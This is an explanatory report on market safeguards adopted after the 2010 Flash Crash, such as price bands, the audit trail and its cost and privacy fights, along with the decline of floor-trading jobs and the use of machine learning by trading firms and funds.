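The exchanges and FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, proposed the single-stock pauses on 18 May 2010, according to HousingWire. The SEC (2010) approved them on 10 June. If a share's price moved 10% or more in five minutes, every market had to stop trading it for the next five minutes. At first the rule covered only companies in the S&P 500 and was set to last until December. In September the SEC (2010) extended it to the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, and to some exchange-traded funds.

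This kind of pause starts only after the price has moved, so a single mistaken trade can trigger it. The first pause, in June 2010, followed an erroneous trade that had doubled the price of Washington Post Company shares.

The limit up-limit down bands replaced these pauses and block trades outside a set price range. The bands extend 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes for heavily traded shares, and 10% for others, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC Approves New Circuit Breakers to Control Market Volatility*. If a large company's share has averaged $40, no exchange can trade it below $38, so nobody could sell at one cent, as some Accenture holders did. If the best quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

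However, the price bands can't ensure that there are buyers. In August 2015, trading pauses in some shares left traders unsure what the funds holding those shares were worth, which probably made the funds' prices fall further. The exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

Market-wide halts are much older. After the 1987 crash the exchanges agreed to stop all trading if the Dow fell far enough, and the SEC approved this in October 1988. No market-wide halt occurred on 6 May 2010, because the first threshold was then a 10% fall and the Dow fell by a little over 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m., and the fund group's program started selling at 2:32. In 2012 the SEC approved a lower threshold, a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which would probably have halted the market on 6 May 2010. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic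 began.

### Checking the firms' software

The SEC proposed the market access rule before the Flash Crash. Some brokers let trading firms send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without checking them first, because checking took time. The consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that such orders accounted for 38% of American share volume. The rule requires a broker's own systems to block an order before it reaches an exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like a mistake.

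The SEC's market access rule had been in force for a year when Knight Capital had its accident, yet Knight's position limit still could not block an order. The "working" column therefore shows when firms had to comply, though some may comply much later.

Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) covers exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading systems. They must test their software, keep backup systems and promptly report serious failures to the SEC. The rule replaced voluntary guidance that the SEC first issued in 1989. Knight's accident was one of the reasons for the rule, but it does not cover ordinary brokers such as Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

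In the European Union, MiFID II, the successor to the 2007 directive on share trading, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its regulator, test its programs and be able to cancel all its orders at once. A firm that uses an algorithm to make markets must agree to keep quoting prices for part of the day, unless conditions are exceptional. Exchanges must be able to halt trading and must limit how many orders a firm sends for each trade. The rules were due to apply in January 2017, but the EU postponed them by a year because regulators' and firms' data systems were not ready. Germany had already passed its own law on high-frequency trading in 2013.

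The CFTC's Regulation AT would have set similar requirements for American futures. It would also have made trading firms keep their source code where the CFTC and the Justice Department could inspect it without a subpoena. The firms objected strongly because they regarded their code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC softened this part in 2016, withdrew the whole proposal in 2020, and then adopted three short principles that leave the details to the exchanges. The exchanges already had some controls, including the five-second stop that ended the E-mini's fall in 2010.

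### Why it took five months to reconstruct one afternoon

CFTC staff had finished a second-by-second study of the E-mini order book by early July 2010, according to the SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the release that adopted the audit trail rule. The E-mini trades on one exchange, which had a complete record. Shares traded on many markets, and SEC economists needed the order books of thousands of stocks to see whether buyers had also disappeared from the stock market, and whether they had left before or after the buyers in futures.

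They first tried to combine the records of FINRA and several exchanges. They could link these well enough to show the trades in a particular stock, but they couldn't identify duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence. They then merged more than 5.3 billion order records from the four exchanges that could supply them. Even small changes to the method took a lot of computer time to test. The work took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of the day's activity.

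Finding out who had traded was harder still. Regulators got customers' names mainly from "blue sheets", forms that brokers fill in on request, which gave the date of a trade but not the time. The exchanges' records gave the time and the broker but not the customer. A trader could post large sell orders through one broker to push a price down, then buy at the lower price through another. The exchanges' records would show two unconnected brokers, and the blue sheets might show the trader under two different names. To match a customer to an exact time, the SEC's staff could need a third set of records from the brokers' own systems, and this could take many months.

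The release cites a 1990 Senate report that had already said the blue-sheet system was not designed for reconstructing a day's trading.

### What the audit trail records

The consolidated audit trail tracks each order in American shares and listed options from when a broker receives or creates it until it is filled or canceled. Every broker and exchange that handles the order reports what it did, with the time, price and size, and software links the reports into a chain. If a broker splits a fund's order for 30,000 shares into 300 pieces and sends them to ten markets, a regulator can trace each piece back to the fund's order. A code identifies the same customer across brokers.

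The audit trail does not cover futures. If the events of 6 May 2010 happened again, the audit trail would show how the selling spread through shares, but the SEC would still need the CFTC's records to see the fund group's orders.

The SEC proposed the consolidated audit trail on 26 May 2010, with real-time reports and a single identifier for each order from start to finish. After brokers and exchanges objected to the cost, the SEC instead required reports by 8 a.m. on the next trading day and let the exchanges work out how to link them. The commissioners adopted the rule 3–2, and Bloomberg Law's *SEC Adopts Rule for Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) reports that the dissenters objected to these changes.

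The rule gave the exchanges and FINRA 270 days to submit a joint plan. They took until September 2014, and the SEC approved the plan in November 2016. Their contractor, Thesys Technologies, missed the first deadline in 2017, and they replaced it with FINRA in 2019. Brokers began reporting in 2020. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) dates full implementation to July 2024.

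### Costs, privacy and the courts

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it estimated that the database would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. The plan was based on an estimate of about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth probably came from options. The exchanges' public feed carried a median of 8.8 billion option quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025.

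The cost per million records was about $3.80 in the original estimate and $1.60 in 2025. The two record counts may not be exactly comparable, but the drop suggests that most of the overrun came from the growth of automated quoting rather than from waste. Each quote costs a trading firm almost nothing to send, but regulators then have to store and link it.

The SEC has since cut costs, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. One cut, described in Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan* (2026), lets the exchanges delete all data more than three years old. American authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash. In a similar case involving shares, the records might be gone by then unless an investigator had saved a copy.

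The original plan also required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The American Securities Association, which represents regional brokers, argued that collecting such data violated the constitutional right to privacy. The SEC dropped social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and birth years for American individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and allowed the exchanges to erase the personal data they already held. The plan still includes the code that links each customer's orders.

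A regulator who wants the customer's name now has to ask the broker through the blue-sheet system, which gives brokers ten business days to answer. According to one comment the SEC received, a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. The change removed one large store of personal data but left regulators dependent on an older system with its own security problems.

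The longest dispute has been over who pays for the database. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost between exchanges and brokers. The American Securities Association and Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck the formula down. The court said the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers and had not updated its cost estimate. The exchanges kept the database running on reserves built up under that formula.

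The SEC approved a replacement formula in March 2026. Buyers' brokers pay a third of the cost, sellers' brokers pay a third, and the exchanges and FINRA together pay the rest, based on the number of shares traded. Brokers have no vote on how the exchanges and FINRA spend the money. An appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law does not let outsiders vote on the committees that run joint plans of this kind. Opponents challenged the formula in court within days, and it expires in March 2028 in any case.

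Few of the parties want to abolish the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In June 2026 FINRA (2026) called the CAT's role essential, and the exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* argued that the SEC should run the system and ask Congress to fund it.

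The SEC's proposal of 20 November 2026 would do this. The National Law Review reports that the SEC blames some of the difficulty on joint ownership by 29 exchanges and other bodies. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same information as now, but to the SEC or a contractor it chooses. Brokers would probably still pay indirectly, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which usually pass them on. The public has 60 days from official publication to comment. Accounting Today's *SEC Weighs Direct Funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*, written in August, said that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

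### Why some rules were quick

The exchanges introduced the single-stock pauses quickly because they needed little help. They had proposed the rule themselves and already had software for halting a stock. All of them stood to lose if investors stopped trusting prices. The first version was a six-month trial on 500 companies, so a badly chosen threshold would not have done lasting harm.

The audit trail required competing exchanges to design one system together and brokers of every size to rewrite their reporting software. Regulators would benefit most, while the exchanges and brokers would pay. Each party had reason to argue about the details and little to lose from delay. Before the SEC could decide how to divide the cost, it had to settle who owned the system, and it is still reconsidering that.

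Privacy objections also slowed some of the rules. For both Regulation AT and the audit trail, regulators sought information that firms or customers wanted to keep private, and in both cases the regulators dropped much of what they had asked for. Price limits avoid this problem, because an exchange can refuse a trade at $37.99 without knowing who sent the order or why.

### The Flash Crash in arguments about AI

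Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use the crash to answer the worry that AI will spread into dangerous uses before anyone can control it. They write that as new high-stakes uses appear, "we can and must regulate them", and they give the circuit breakers that followed the crash as their example.

Others, such as Chesterman (2020) in *Move Fast and Break Things*, take the crash as a warning that automated systems can move faster than people can control. In his view, many of the legal problems attributed to machine intelligence come from speed, which changes the effect of activities that were always lawful. He expects circuit breakers to solve only some of these problems. Another of his examples is pricing software, which can match competitors' prices so quickly that prices stay high without an agreement between the sellers, which competition law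 usually requires for a violation. A circuit breaker would not be triggered, because no price moves suddenly.

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), apply the idea of a flash crash to war. Automated weapons that respond to one another could turn an accident into a "flash war" before commanders could intervene.

The table supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of the first response, since few regulators have ever acted faster than the SEC did in May and June 2010. But exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since 1988, so regulators in 2010 were extending a familiar tool to individual shares. Regulators in a field with no such tool would probably take longer to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety rules to slow the adoption of AI where errors have serious consequences, but trading offers little support for that. Programs did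 much of the trading before most of the rules in the table existed, and there is little sign that the rules slowed their adoption.

The warnings are right that regulators could not follow events, which took months to reconstruct. But the E-mini's automatic stop worked before anybody knew the cause, because it depended only on a price and every order passed through one exchange's computers. Chesterman's pricing programs produce no sudden price move that could trigger a stop, and two armies have no shared exchange that could halt them both. Regulators in 2010 could also learn from a crash that mostly reversed itself, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, whereas the first hour of a war could not be undone.

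Frazier's *Selling Spirals* (2024) discusses a warning by Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, that many firms might come to rely on the same AI model or data source, so that a small fall in prices would make them all sell at once. His recent example is a typing error in an earnings report from the taxi company Lyft, which forecast a rise of 500 basis points in a measure of profitability instead of 50. Trading programs quickly bought the shares, which rose 60% in after-hours trading before people noticed the mistake. Frazier also credits human intervention with reversing the losses of the 2010 flash crash, but programs probably did most of that.

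The bands would limit how far prices fell within a few minutes, but they would not stop identical models from producing the same trades. If many funds' models all signaled a sale, prices could fall again after each pause. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Frazier cites, expects the number of models to grow and firms to profit from having different ones, which would make a crash less likely. Whether it does depends on how many models firms use, which outsiders can't see.

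Frazier lists several remedies. Albert Kyle, a co-author of the main study of the 2010 crash, proposes that traders state a total quantity and a maximum speed, and that exchanges fill each order gradually. Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, proposes that large institutions send regulators encrypted reports of their positions, so they could see a common risk building without learning who held what. Frazier also hoped that a rule the SEC proposed in 2023 on firms' use of predictive software would help somewhat, though it dealt mainly with conflicts of interest between firms and their clients. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025. None of the rules in the table limits how many firms can rely on the same model.

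## 1998 to 2026: what happened to floor traders, specialists and bank dealers

American employment statistics do not show how many people worked on trading floors, because they group floor traders with stockbrokers and other financial sales staff, and floor clerks with clerks in brokers' back offices. The available numbers come mostly from newspapers, exchanges and traders, who counted different groups at different dates.

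### London's floor traders

Gledhill reported in 1999, in *Bleak futures for Liffe locals as pits close*, that the number of locals at LIFFE, London's futures exchange, had fallen from a peak of about 600 to fewer than 150. The job had needed no formal qualifications, and Terry Crawley, a former carpet layer, earned £8 million a year at his peak.

Banks and brokers had traders on the floor alongside the locals. *The Impact of New Technology on the Markets* (Hodson, 1999), a lecture by LIFFE's former chief executive, describes the runners and clerks who supported them by carrying orders and recording trades. The Independent's *Snapshots of '99* mentions "thousands of traders uprooted", but this is a loose figure from a photo caption. LIFFE also cut 130 of its own jobs in 1998 (The Herald, 1998), and a year later its chairman was halving the staff to match the fees of its German rival.

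Hodson said that increasing numbers of locals were making a very satisfactory living on screens, although they had to take larger positions and hold them for longer. He was not a neutral observer, since his vote had helped win a divided board over to electronic trading in 1997.

*Out of the Pits*, by the anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom, gives a much bleaker account. Zaloom joined a London trading firm as a trainee in September 2000. Freddie, a colleague from the LIFFE floor, guessed that 40% of his friends there had tried trading on screens and that about 85% of those had given up. If he was right, about 6% were still trading. The firm's trainer expected 5% to 10% to move to screens successfully. Some of Freddie's friends were driving minicabs, which he said was hard for people used to making £10,000 a month. His own best month on the screen had recently brought in £800.

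Both estimates are guesses by people at one firm. Hodson may still have been right about a different group of traders. Those who chose to move while the pits were open probably expected to do well, whereas those who stayed until the end had to move or leave.

Screen trading also required different skills. In a pit, traders could see who was buying, and it helped to be tall and loud. On a screen, everyone saw the same numbers, and profit depended on noticing a change and clicking quickly. Zaloom's fellow trainees sometimes pressed the wrong mouse button, which made a trade immediately instead of adding an order to the queue. Gledhill tells of Steven Humphries, a young local who moved to LIFFE's electronic system and lost about £750,000 of his backers' money in one bet on British government bonds.

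Zaloom's firm hired university graduates in their early twenties, many with little experience in finance, and gave them fixed hours and a bonus. Most of the older traders worked for a percentage of their profits and set their own hours. Banks in London were also replacing dealers without degrees with graduates, partly because swaps and options were more complicated than the products the older dealers knew. A floor trader looking for work in 2000 therefore faced better-educated competitors as well as new technology.

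### Futures traders in New York and Chicago

American futures trading moved to screens more slowly, which gave traders more time to adapt. In *Trader Survival*, Boyd and Kurov (2012) used records of individual trades to study NYMEX, New York's energy exchange, when it introduced electronic trading alongside its pits. Most floor traders adapted, but more left than before, and the profits of those who stayed fell sharply. Experienced and profitable traders were more likely to last, and so were those who traded several energy products or used both the floor and the screens.

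While the pit was the only market, scalpers, who hold a position very briefly to earn a small margin, were less likely than other traders to quit. They became more likely to fail once the pit had electronic competition. This fits Hodson's remark about holding positions for longer, since market-making programs are best at quick trades for a small margin.

These NYMEX traders still had a pit to work in. When Chicago's ten-year Treasury pit closed, most of the traders who had worked there for their own accounts disappeared from the regulator's data. They had stayed on the floor longer than other floor traders, so they may have been the least suited to screens.

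Clerks and runners had fewer alternatives, because they had no trading record to take elsewhere. When the New York Board of Trade closed its futures pits in February 2008, 1,000 traders and support staff lost their jobs, according to InformIT's *The New Commodity Trading Guide*. That number may be a little high, because some options pits stayed open until 2012. More than 90% of the exchange's trading had already moved to screens, so many of these people had kept their jobs long after most orders left the floor.

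Illinois Issues' *Another floor* (1999) predicted that many of the thousands of supporting jobs in Chicago would move to the head offices of customers' firms. In the same article, a former head of a Chicago investment house predicted that employers would want workers with more education and technical training. CNN Money (2000) forecast that thousands of jobs on the Board of Trade's floor would disappear if electronic trading won. These forecasts are hard to check without a count of Chicago's floor staff at their peak.

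Former floor traders who talk to the industry press have usually done well. Morrison (2015) interviewed several for the futures industry's trade association, including Lee Stern, who had spent 50 years in the pits and said he now traded larger amounts than he had there. Smith (2021), in *Farewell open outcry*, spoke to Mike Cavanaugh, who left the Board of Trade's floor in 2003 for an online brokerage and later became a managing partner of an investment fund. Another former trader, Farley Owens, had become president of a company that makes trading software.

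These careers are probably not typical, because an industry magazine is unlikely to interview somebody who left the industry. Cavanaugh joked that LIFFE's closure had produced the wealthiest cab drivers in the world. Scott Shellady, who was trading in London when the floor closed, told Morrison that the sudden change had helped by forcing people to adapt at once, but Freddie's account of his friends suggests that many could not.

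Exchanges gave floor traders some practical help. When CME Group announced in 2016 that it would close its last New York pits, it planned to offer them space to work at screens, according to Fortune's *CME Is Shutting Down Its New York Trading Floor* (2016). But few traders were left by then. A hedge fund partner who had worked with them said the floor's population had "dwindled to almost nothing".

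### The New York Stock Exchange floor

| Who was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the floor | 3,000 in 2000 | 1,500 in May 2010 |
| Floor traders | About 5,000 in the early 2000s | Under 1,000 (undated) |
| Brokers who held seats | 1,366 just before the exchange went public | About 800 after it went public |
| Firms on the floor | 40 in the 1990s | 5 expected (undated) |

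The numbers of people working on the floor come from the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010), and those for floor traders from the Financial Markets Group, a research centre at the London School of Economics. Together they imply more traders than people on the floor, which is impossible. The Financial Markets Group's higher number may include clerks and exchange staff whom the newspaper left out. The count of seat holders comes from Financial Planning's *NYSE Brokers Dwindle to 800*, and the count of firms from Newser's summary of a news agency's report. Every row shows a fall of at least 40%.

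The floor's remaining brokers have a narrower job. According to NYSE (2026), orders sent through them make up more than half of the closing auction, which sets each stock's official closing price. Index funds usually want to trade at that price, so the growth of index investing has probably helped these brokers. NYSE was promoting its floor, though, and did not say how many people handle these orders.

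### What Goldman Sachs paid for the largest specialist firm

In September 2000 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay $6.5 billion for Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, the largest specialist firm on the New York Stock Exchange. It also set aside $900 million in shares to keep the firm's employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal for Spear Leeds Lifts Goldman Shares to Record Close* (2000). In 2014 Goldman sold the unit that worked on the exchange floor. By then analysts valued it at $30 million or less, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Better Markets.

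The later price was more than 99% below the earlier one, but the earlier price had bought Goldman much more than the floor unit. Goldman Sachs (2000) announced that Spear Leeds was also the third-largest Nasdaq market maker and the largest American firm in clearing, which means settling trades for other firms. Goldman later used parts of the business to develop its own electronic trading platforms.

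If the specialist work accounted for a third of the price, it was worth about $2.2 billion in 2000 and lost almost 99% of its value by 2014. If it accounted for a tenth, or $650 million, it lost about 95%. The job still existed, and the Dutch trading firm IMC, which bought the unit, took over market making in more than 630 securities, according to an announcement published by Mondo Visione.

One reason was that specialists handled much less of the trading. Financial Planning reported that the share of trades they took part in had fallen from one in seven to one in 30 over five years. They also earned less on each trade after the switch to prices in cents.

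### From 600 traders to two

The best-known figure about lost trading jobs comes from Marty Chavez, who ran Goldman's technology. Credit Suisse analysts who spoke to him in 2015 wrote that Goldman had 600 people in New York making markets in American stocks in 2000 and fewer than 10 by 2015, according to Business Insider India's *One statistic perfectly encapsulates the impact of technology on Wall Street jobs* (2015). In January 2017, Chavez told a Harvard symposium that the 600 had become "two people and a lot of software", according to Harvard SEAS's *An economy of algorithms* (2017).

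MIT Technology Review (2017) helped spread the claim a month later, but changed its meaning. It described the 600 as Goldman's whole New York desk for trading American shares and reported that only two equity traders were left. Chavez had spoken only of market makers, and large banks also employ sales traders, who take clients' orders and advise on how to carry them out.

The same article cites an estimate by Coalition, a research firm, that electronic trades brought in nearly 45% of revenue from trading shares. More than half of the revenue therefore still came from trades that people handled, which is hard to reconcile with a large bank having only two equity traders.

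The claim also leaves out the 200 engineers who, according to MIT Technology Review, supported the trading programs. With them included, the group shrank by two thirds, from 600 people to about 202. The true fall was probably larger, since the traders of 2000 must have had some engineers too. Chavez gave a similar ratio for currency trading, saying one engineer could replace four traders.

The claim also omits what happened to the other 598, some of whom may have retired or moved to other desks. The starting date matters too, because 2000 was the height of a boom in technology shares, when banks had unusually large trading desks.

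### Automation, recessions and lower prices

Machines were only one cause of the losses. Share prices crashed after 2000 and again in 2008, commissions fell, and index funds, which need little advice from brokers, took a growing share of investors' money. The losses in London are easier to attribute to the switch to screens, because LIFFE closed its pits between 1998 and 2000, during a boom. The New York Board of Trade's markets also carried on much as before without their pit workers.

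Daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange fell by only about a tenth between 2005 and 2009, while the number of floor traders fell by half in five years, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Newser. The two periods may not match exactly, but if each share had needed as much work as before, the floor would have lost only about a tenth of its traders. Most of the fall must therefore have come from using fewer people per share.

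That still doesn't prove that automation alone cut the jobs. Brokers and specialists who earned less on each share had to reduce their costs, whether or not machines could do the work as well as people could. Automation also contributed to those lower earnings, since it helped bring down spreads and commissions.

The available figures aren't enough to separate the causes of job losses among bank dealers. Chavez gave numbers only for 2000, 2015 and 2017. If most of the 600 had left by 2003, the crash and the switch to prices in cents would be likely explanations, whereas competition from high-frequency market makers would be more likely if most left after 2007. Total employment in the securities industry doesn't settle the question either, because replacing 500 dealers with 500 engineers would leave it unchanged.

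### The people who replaced them

By early 2017 Goldman had about 9,000 engineers, a third of its staff, according to MIT Technology Review. Most of them did not work on share trading. New regulations also created jobs, since firms needed people to test algorithms, set trading limits and report orders to the audit trail.

The people who stayed were well paid. Coalition put average pay in equity sales, trading and research at the 12 largest investment banks at $500,000 a year. Tom Davenport, a professor at Babson College, expected senior bankers at Goldman to earn even more, because there were fewer junior staff to share the profits with.

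Trading firms can also increase their revenue without hiring many more people. A floor specialist could handle only a few stocks, but a program that quotes 100 stocks can quote 1,000 with little extra work. Spear Leeds had 2,500 employees and $1.3 billion in revenue in 2000, about $520,000 per employee, according to the company profile *Spear, Leeds & Kellogg*. Many of the firms now doing this work are private and publish little about their staff, so they are hard to compare with Spear Leeds. Their revenue per employee is probably much higher, but it is harder to judge how much of it reaches ordinary staff, because the owners and a few senior traders may take most of the profit.

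## 2010 to 2026: machine learning in trading firms and investment funds

Most of the programs that replaced dealers and specialists followed hand-written rules, and people still decided what to own. Machine learning could in principle make that decision, but by late 2026 it rarely did. By then, some firms that hold positions for seconds or minutes had come to depend on machine learning.

### What the surveys count

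In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published their fourth survey of AI in British finance. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that replied used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the respondents and the questions had changed. The 86% includes both firms that use chatbots to summarise reports and firms whose models buy shares.

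Firms can use a model to read company accounts or rank shares for an analyst who decides what to buy, to carry out purchases that somebody else has chosen, or to make forecasts that determine what a fund owns. Most of the uses that firms report are helping analysts or doing ordinary office work. Of the 105 firms that answered the full British survey, 80% had AI agents, programs built on language models that can operate other software, but only 2% had given an agent broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to do things like executing trades, even when planned uses are included.

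The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) also gives a figure of 2%, for the share of AI uses that made decisions fully autonomously. The 2026 figure is a share of firms, so comparing the two can't show whether autonomy has grown.

*AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, covers 728 firms that responded in the third quarter of 2025. They reported 836 uses of AI, about half of them in production.

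| Use of AI | Number out of 836 |
|---|---|
| Managing a portfolio's risk | 20 |
| Optimising a portfolio | 19 |
| Algorithmic trading | 10 |
| High-frequency trading | 3 |
| Automated investment advice | 2 |

These add up to 54, or about 6%. They probably understate the role of machine learning in trading, because a model that trades billions of euros a day counts once, just as a translation tool does. The sample also misses many important trading firms. Portugal and Malta supplied 319 of the responses and the Netherlands eight, although several of Europe's largest market makers are based in Amsterdam. In a February briefing on algorithmic trading, ESMA (2026) itself referred to the "extended use" of AI in that field.

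### What funds tell their investors

Funds must describe their strategies in public documents. For ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), analysts searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds and read the passages that mentioned AI or machine learning. They found 145 funds that claimed to use these methods in investing. In early 2024, 106 of these funds were on the market, down from a peak of 115 in mid-2023. They held about €13 billion in total, or roughly 0.1% of the assets in the EU's main class of retail funds.

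AI was the main driver of decisions in only about 30% of the 145 funds, and these held 5% of the 145's money, or less than €1 billion. ESMA cites a similar search of American mutual funds that found 103 funds among 44,582.

The count depends heavily on the definition. Slides by Wong (2025), published by the European Central Bank, report a search of the prospectuses of 87,090 equity funds for a wider list of terms. At least one term appeared in 16,529 of them, though this was only a first screening. ESMA's figure is better at capturing funds that advertise their use of AI than those that use it without promoting it. It also covers few hedge funds, which are the most likely to let a model make investment decisions. As a rough guide to the difference, 54% of asset managers in an industry survey that ESMA cites used AI in their strategies or research, but only 14% considered it a key part of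 the investment process.

### Why daily profits can still teach slowly

A fund knows its return every evening, but most of that daily return is noise, so one day's result is weak evidence of whether a model works. The time needed to test a model depends on its Sharpe ratio, which measures average profit relative to the swings around it.

Suppose a strategy earns an average of 5% a year more than cash, and its yearly return typically lands within about 10 percentage points of that average. Its Sharpe ratio is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. After one year, the average return is uncertain by 10 points. After T years the uncertainty shrinks to 10 ÷ √T, so

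strength of the record = average return ÷ its uncertainty = Sharpe ratio × √T

Statisticians usually want a strength of at least 2. A worthless strategy would reach that by luck about once in 40 tries.

| Sharpe ratio | Time for the expected strength to reach 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years |
| 1 | 4 years |
| 2 | 1 year |
| 4.3, the median high-frequency firm in the E-mini study by Baron and colleagues | About 11 weeks |
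| 10 | About ten trading days |

Even after 16 years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of showing a record that strong. It also does worse than cash in about three years out of ten. When that happens, its owners can't easily tell whether they were unlucky or the strategy has stopped working. A strategy with a ratio of 10 loses money on about one day in four, but it should almost never have a losing month.

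Fast firms have high ratios mainly because they trade so often. If the average profit on a trade is one hundredth of the typical swing in a trade's result, and trades are independent, the strength of the record after N trades is 0.01 × √N, which reaches 2 after 40,000 trades. A firm that makes a million trades a year reaches that level in ten trading days, while a fund that makes 2,500 a year needs 16 years, even though both are equally good at picking trades. Real trades are often not independent, since buying shares in 20 banks on the same morning is closer to one bet than to 20, so a fund may need even longer.

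Markets also change while the fund is waiting. If the pattern behind a 0.5 strategy lasts five years, the record will on average have a strength of only 1.1 when the pattern disappears. Other investors can make the pattern disappear sooner by copying the strategy. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published ways of predicting share returns. Profits were 26% lower after the period covered by the original studies, and 58% lower after publication.

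The 26% drop is partly a sign of the remaining problem, which is that some strategies fit old data by chance. If a firm tests 200 worthless strategies on ten years of prices, four or five will probably pass the threshold of 2. The best will typically show a strength of about 2.7, which gives an apparent Sharpe ratio close to 0.9. A machine-learning model searches through far more than 200 combinations. Researchers can hold back some of the data to check the model, but the check gets weaker each time they adjust the model after seeing the results. A fund also can't produce another 60 years of share prices, whereas AlphaZero could get more data by playing more chess.

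### Gains on paper

The best-known evidence for machine learning in investing is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by the economists Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu. They used data on nearly 30,000 American stocks from 1957 to 2016, with 94 characteristics for each stock, such as its recent returns and the company's size. They trained several kinds of model on the early years and tested them on the last 30.

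The best neural networks explained about 0.4% of the variation in individual stocks' monthly returns, compared with 0.16% for a simple regression on three well-known characteristics. Even forecasts this weak can be useful when a portfolio applies them to thousands of stocks. A strategy that bought the tenth of stocks with the best forecasts and bet against the worst tenth, weighting each by company size, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than double the regression's. Weighting stocks equally, which gives tiny companies much more influence, raised the ratio to 2.45.

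The difference between 1.35 and 2.45 suggests that much of the profit came from small stocks, which are expensive to trade. Avramov, Cheng and Metzker (2023) tested this in *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*. Profits from deep-learning forecasts fell considerably when they excluded the smallest companies, financially distressed companies or periods of high volatility. Reasonable trading costs reduced profits further, because the models changed their portfolios so often. The forecasts still had some value, including in recent years, mainly for picking stocks to buy.

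Trading costs also lengthen the time needed to tell whether a strategy works. Suppose a strategy earns 13.5% a year above cash before costs, with annual volatility of 10%, giving it a Sharpe ratio of 1.35. If trading costs 5% of the portfolio's value a year, the ratio falls to 0.85, and the expected time to reach a t-statistic of 2 grows from about two years to more than five.

ESMA found that funds that advertise AI had about the same average quarterly returns, after costs, as other funds from mid-2021 to mid-2024.

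| Type of fund | Funds using AI | Other funds | Range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 1.11% | 0.70% | −0.21 to 1.03 points |
| Bonds | 0.43% | −0.14% | −0.13 to 1.26 points |
| Mixed | 0.38% | 0.31% | −0.30 to 0.43 points |
| Alternative assets | 0.80% | 0.56% | −0.62 to 1.10 points |

The AI funds were ahead in every row, and the lead of 0.41 points a quarter in share funds would be about 1.6% a year. But every range includes zero, so luck could explain all of these leads. Once ESMA adjusted for each fund's benchmark, the AI funds did slightly worse in three of the four groups. The samples were small, with only 35 share funds in the adjusted comparison, and covered only three years, so ESMA could easily have missed a modest real advantage.

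ESMA cites studies of American funds, and their findings are also mixed. One found that AI-run and human-run funds performed similarly, while another found that AI-run funds beat human-run funds but not the market.

### Firms that trade in seconds

A model that forecasts prices a few seconds ahead has much more data to learn from than one that forecasts a month ahead. A program that forecasts the prices of 1,000 stocks every second makes over 23 million forecasts in a New York trading day, and can check each one against the actual price within seconds. A fund that forecasts the same stocks monthly makes 12,000 forecasts a year.

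XTX Markets, a trading firm founded in London in 2015, uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 securities, currencies and other instruments. In 2025 it said it traded about $250 billion a day with about 250 employees and had more than 25,000 graphics processors for research. Hudson River Trading, a New York firm founded in 2002, began with conventional algorithms and later built a deep-learning group under Iain Dunning, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Both firms publish little about how well particular models work, but they probably wouldn't keep paying for so much computing power if they could see within weeks that the models weren't helping.

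Better forecasts also help a market maker avoid trading with better-informed traders. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, describes market makers using self-learning models to do this, and brokers using them to adjust how fast they execute large orders as conditions change. It also reports that the competitive advantage is moving from speed toward the quality of models and the computing power to run them.

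These models are much harder to read than the hand-written rules of the 2000s. Firms still adopted them, but later. Programs were doing much of American share trading by 2007, and heavy spending on machine learning came mostly in the following decade. Some firms started much earlier. Renaissance Technologies, an American hedge fund company, was using statistical pattern-finding in the 1980s. Its Medallion fund returned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm. Medallion trades often, and the firm has limited the fund's size and closed it to outside investors.

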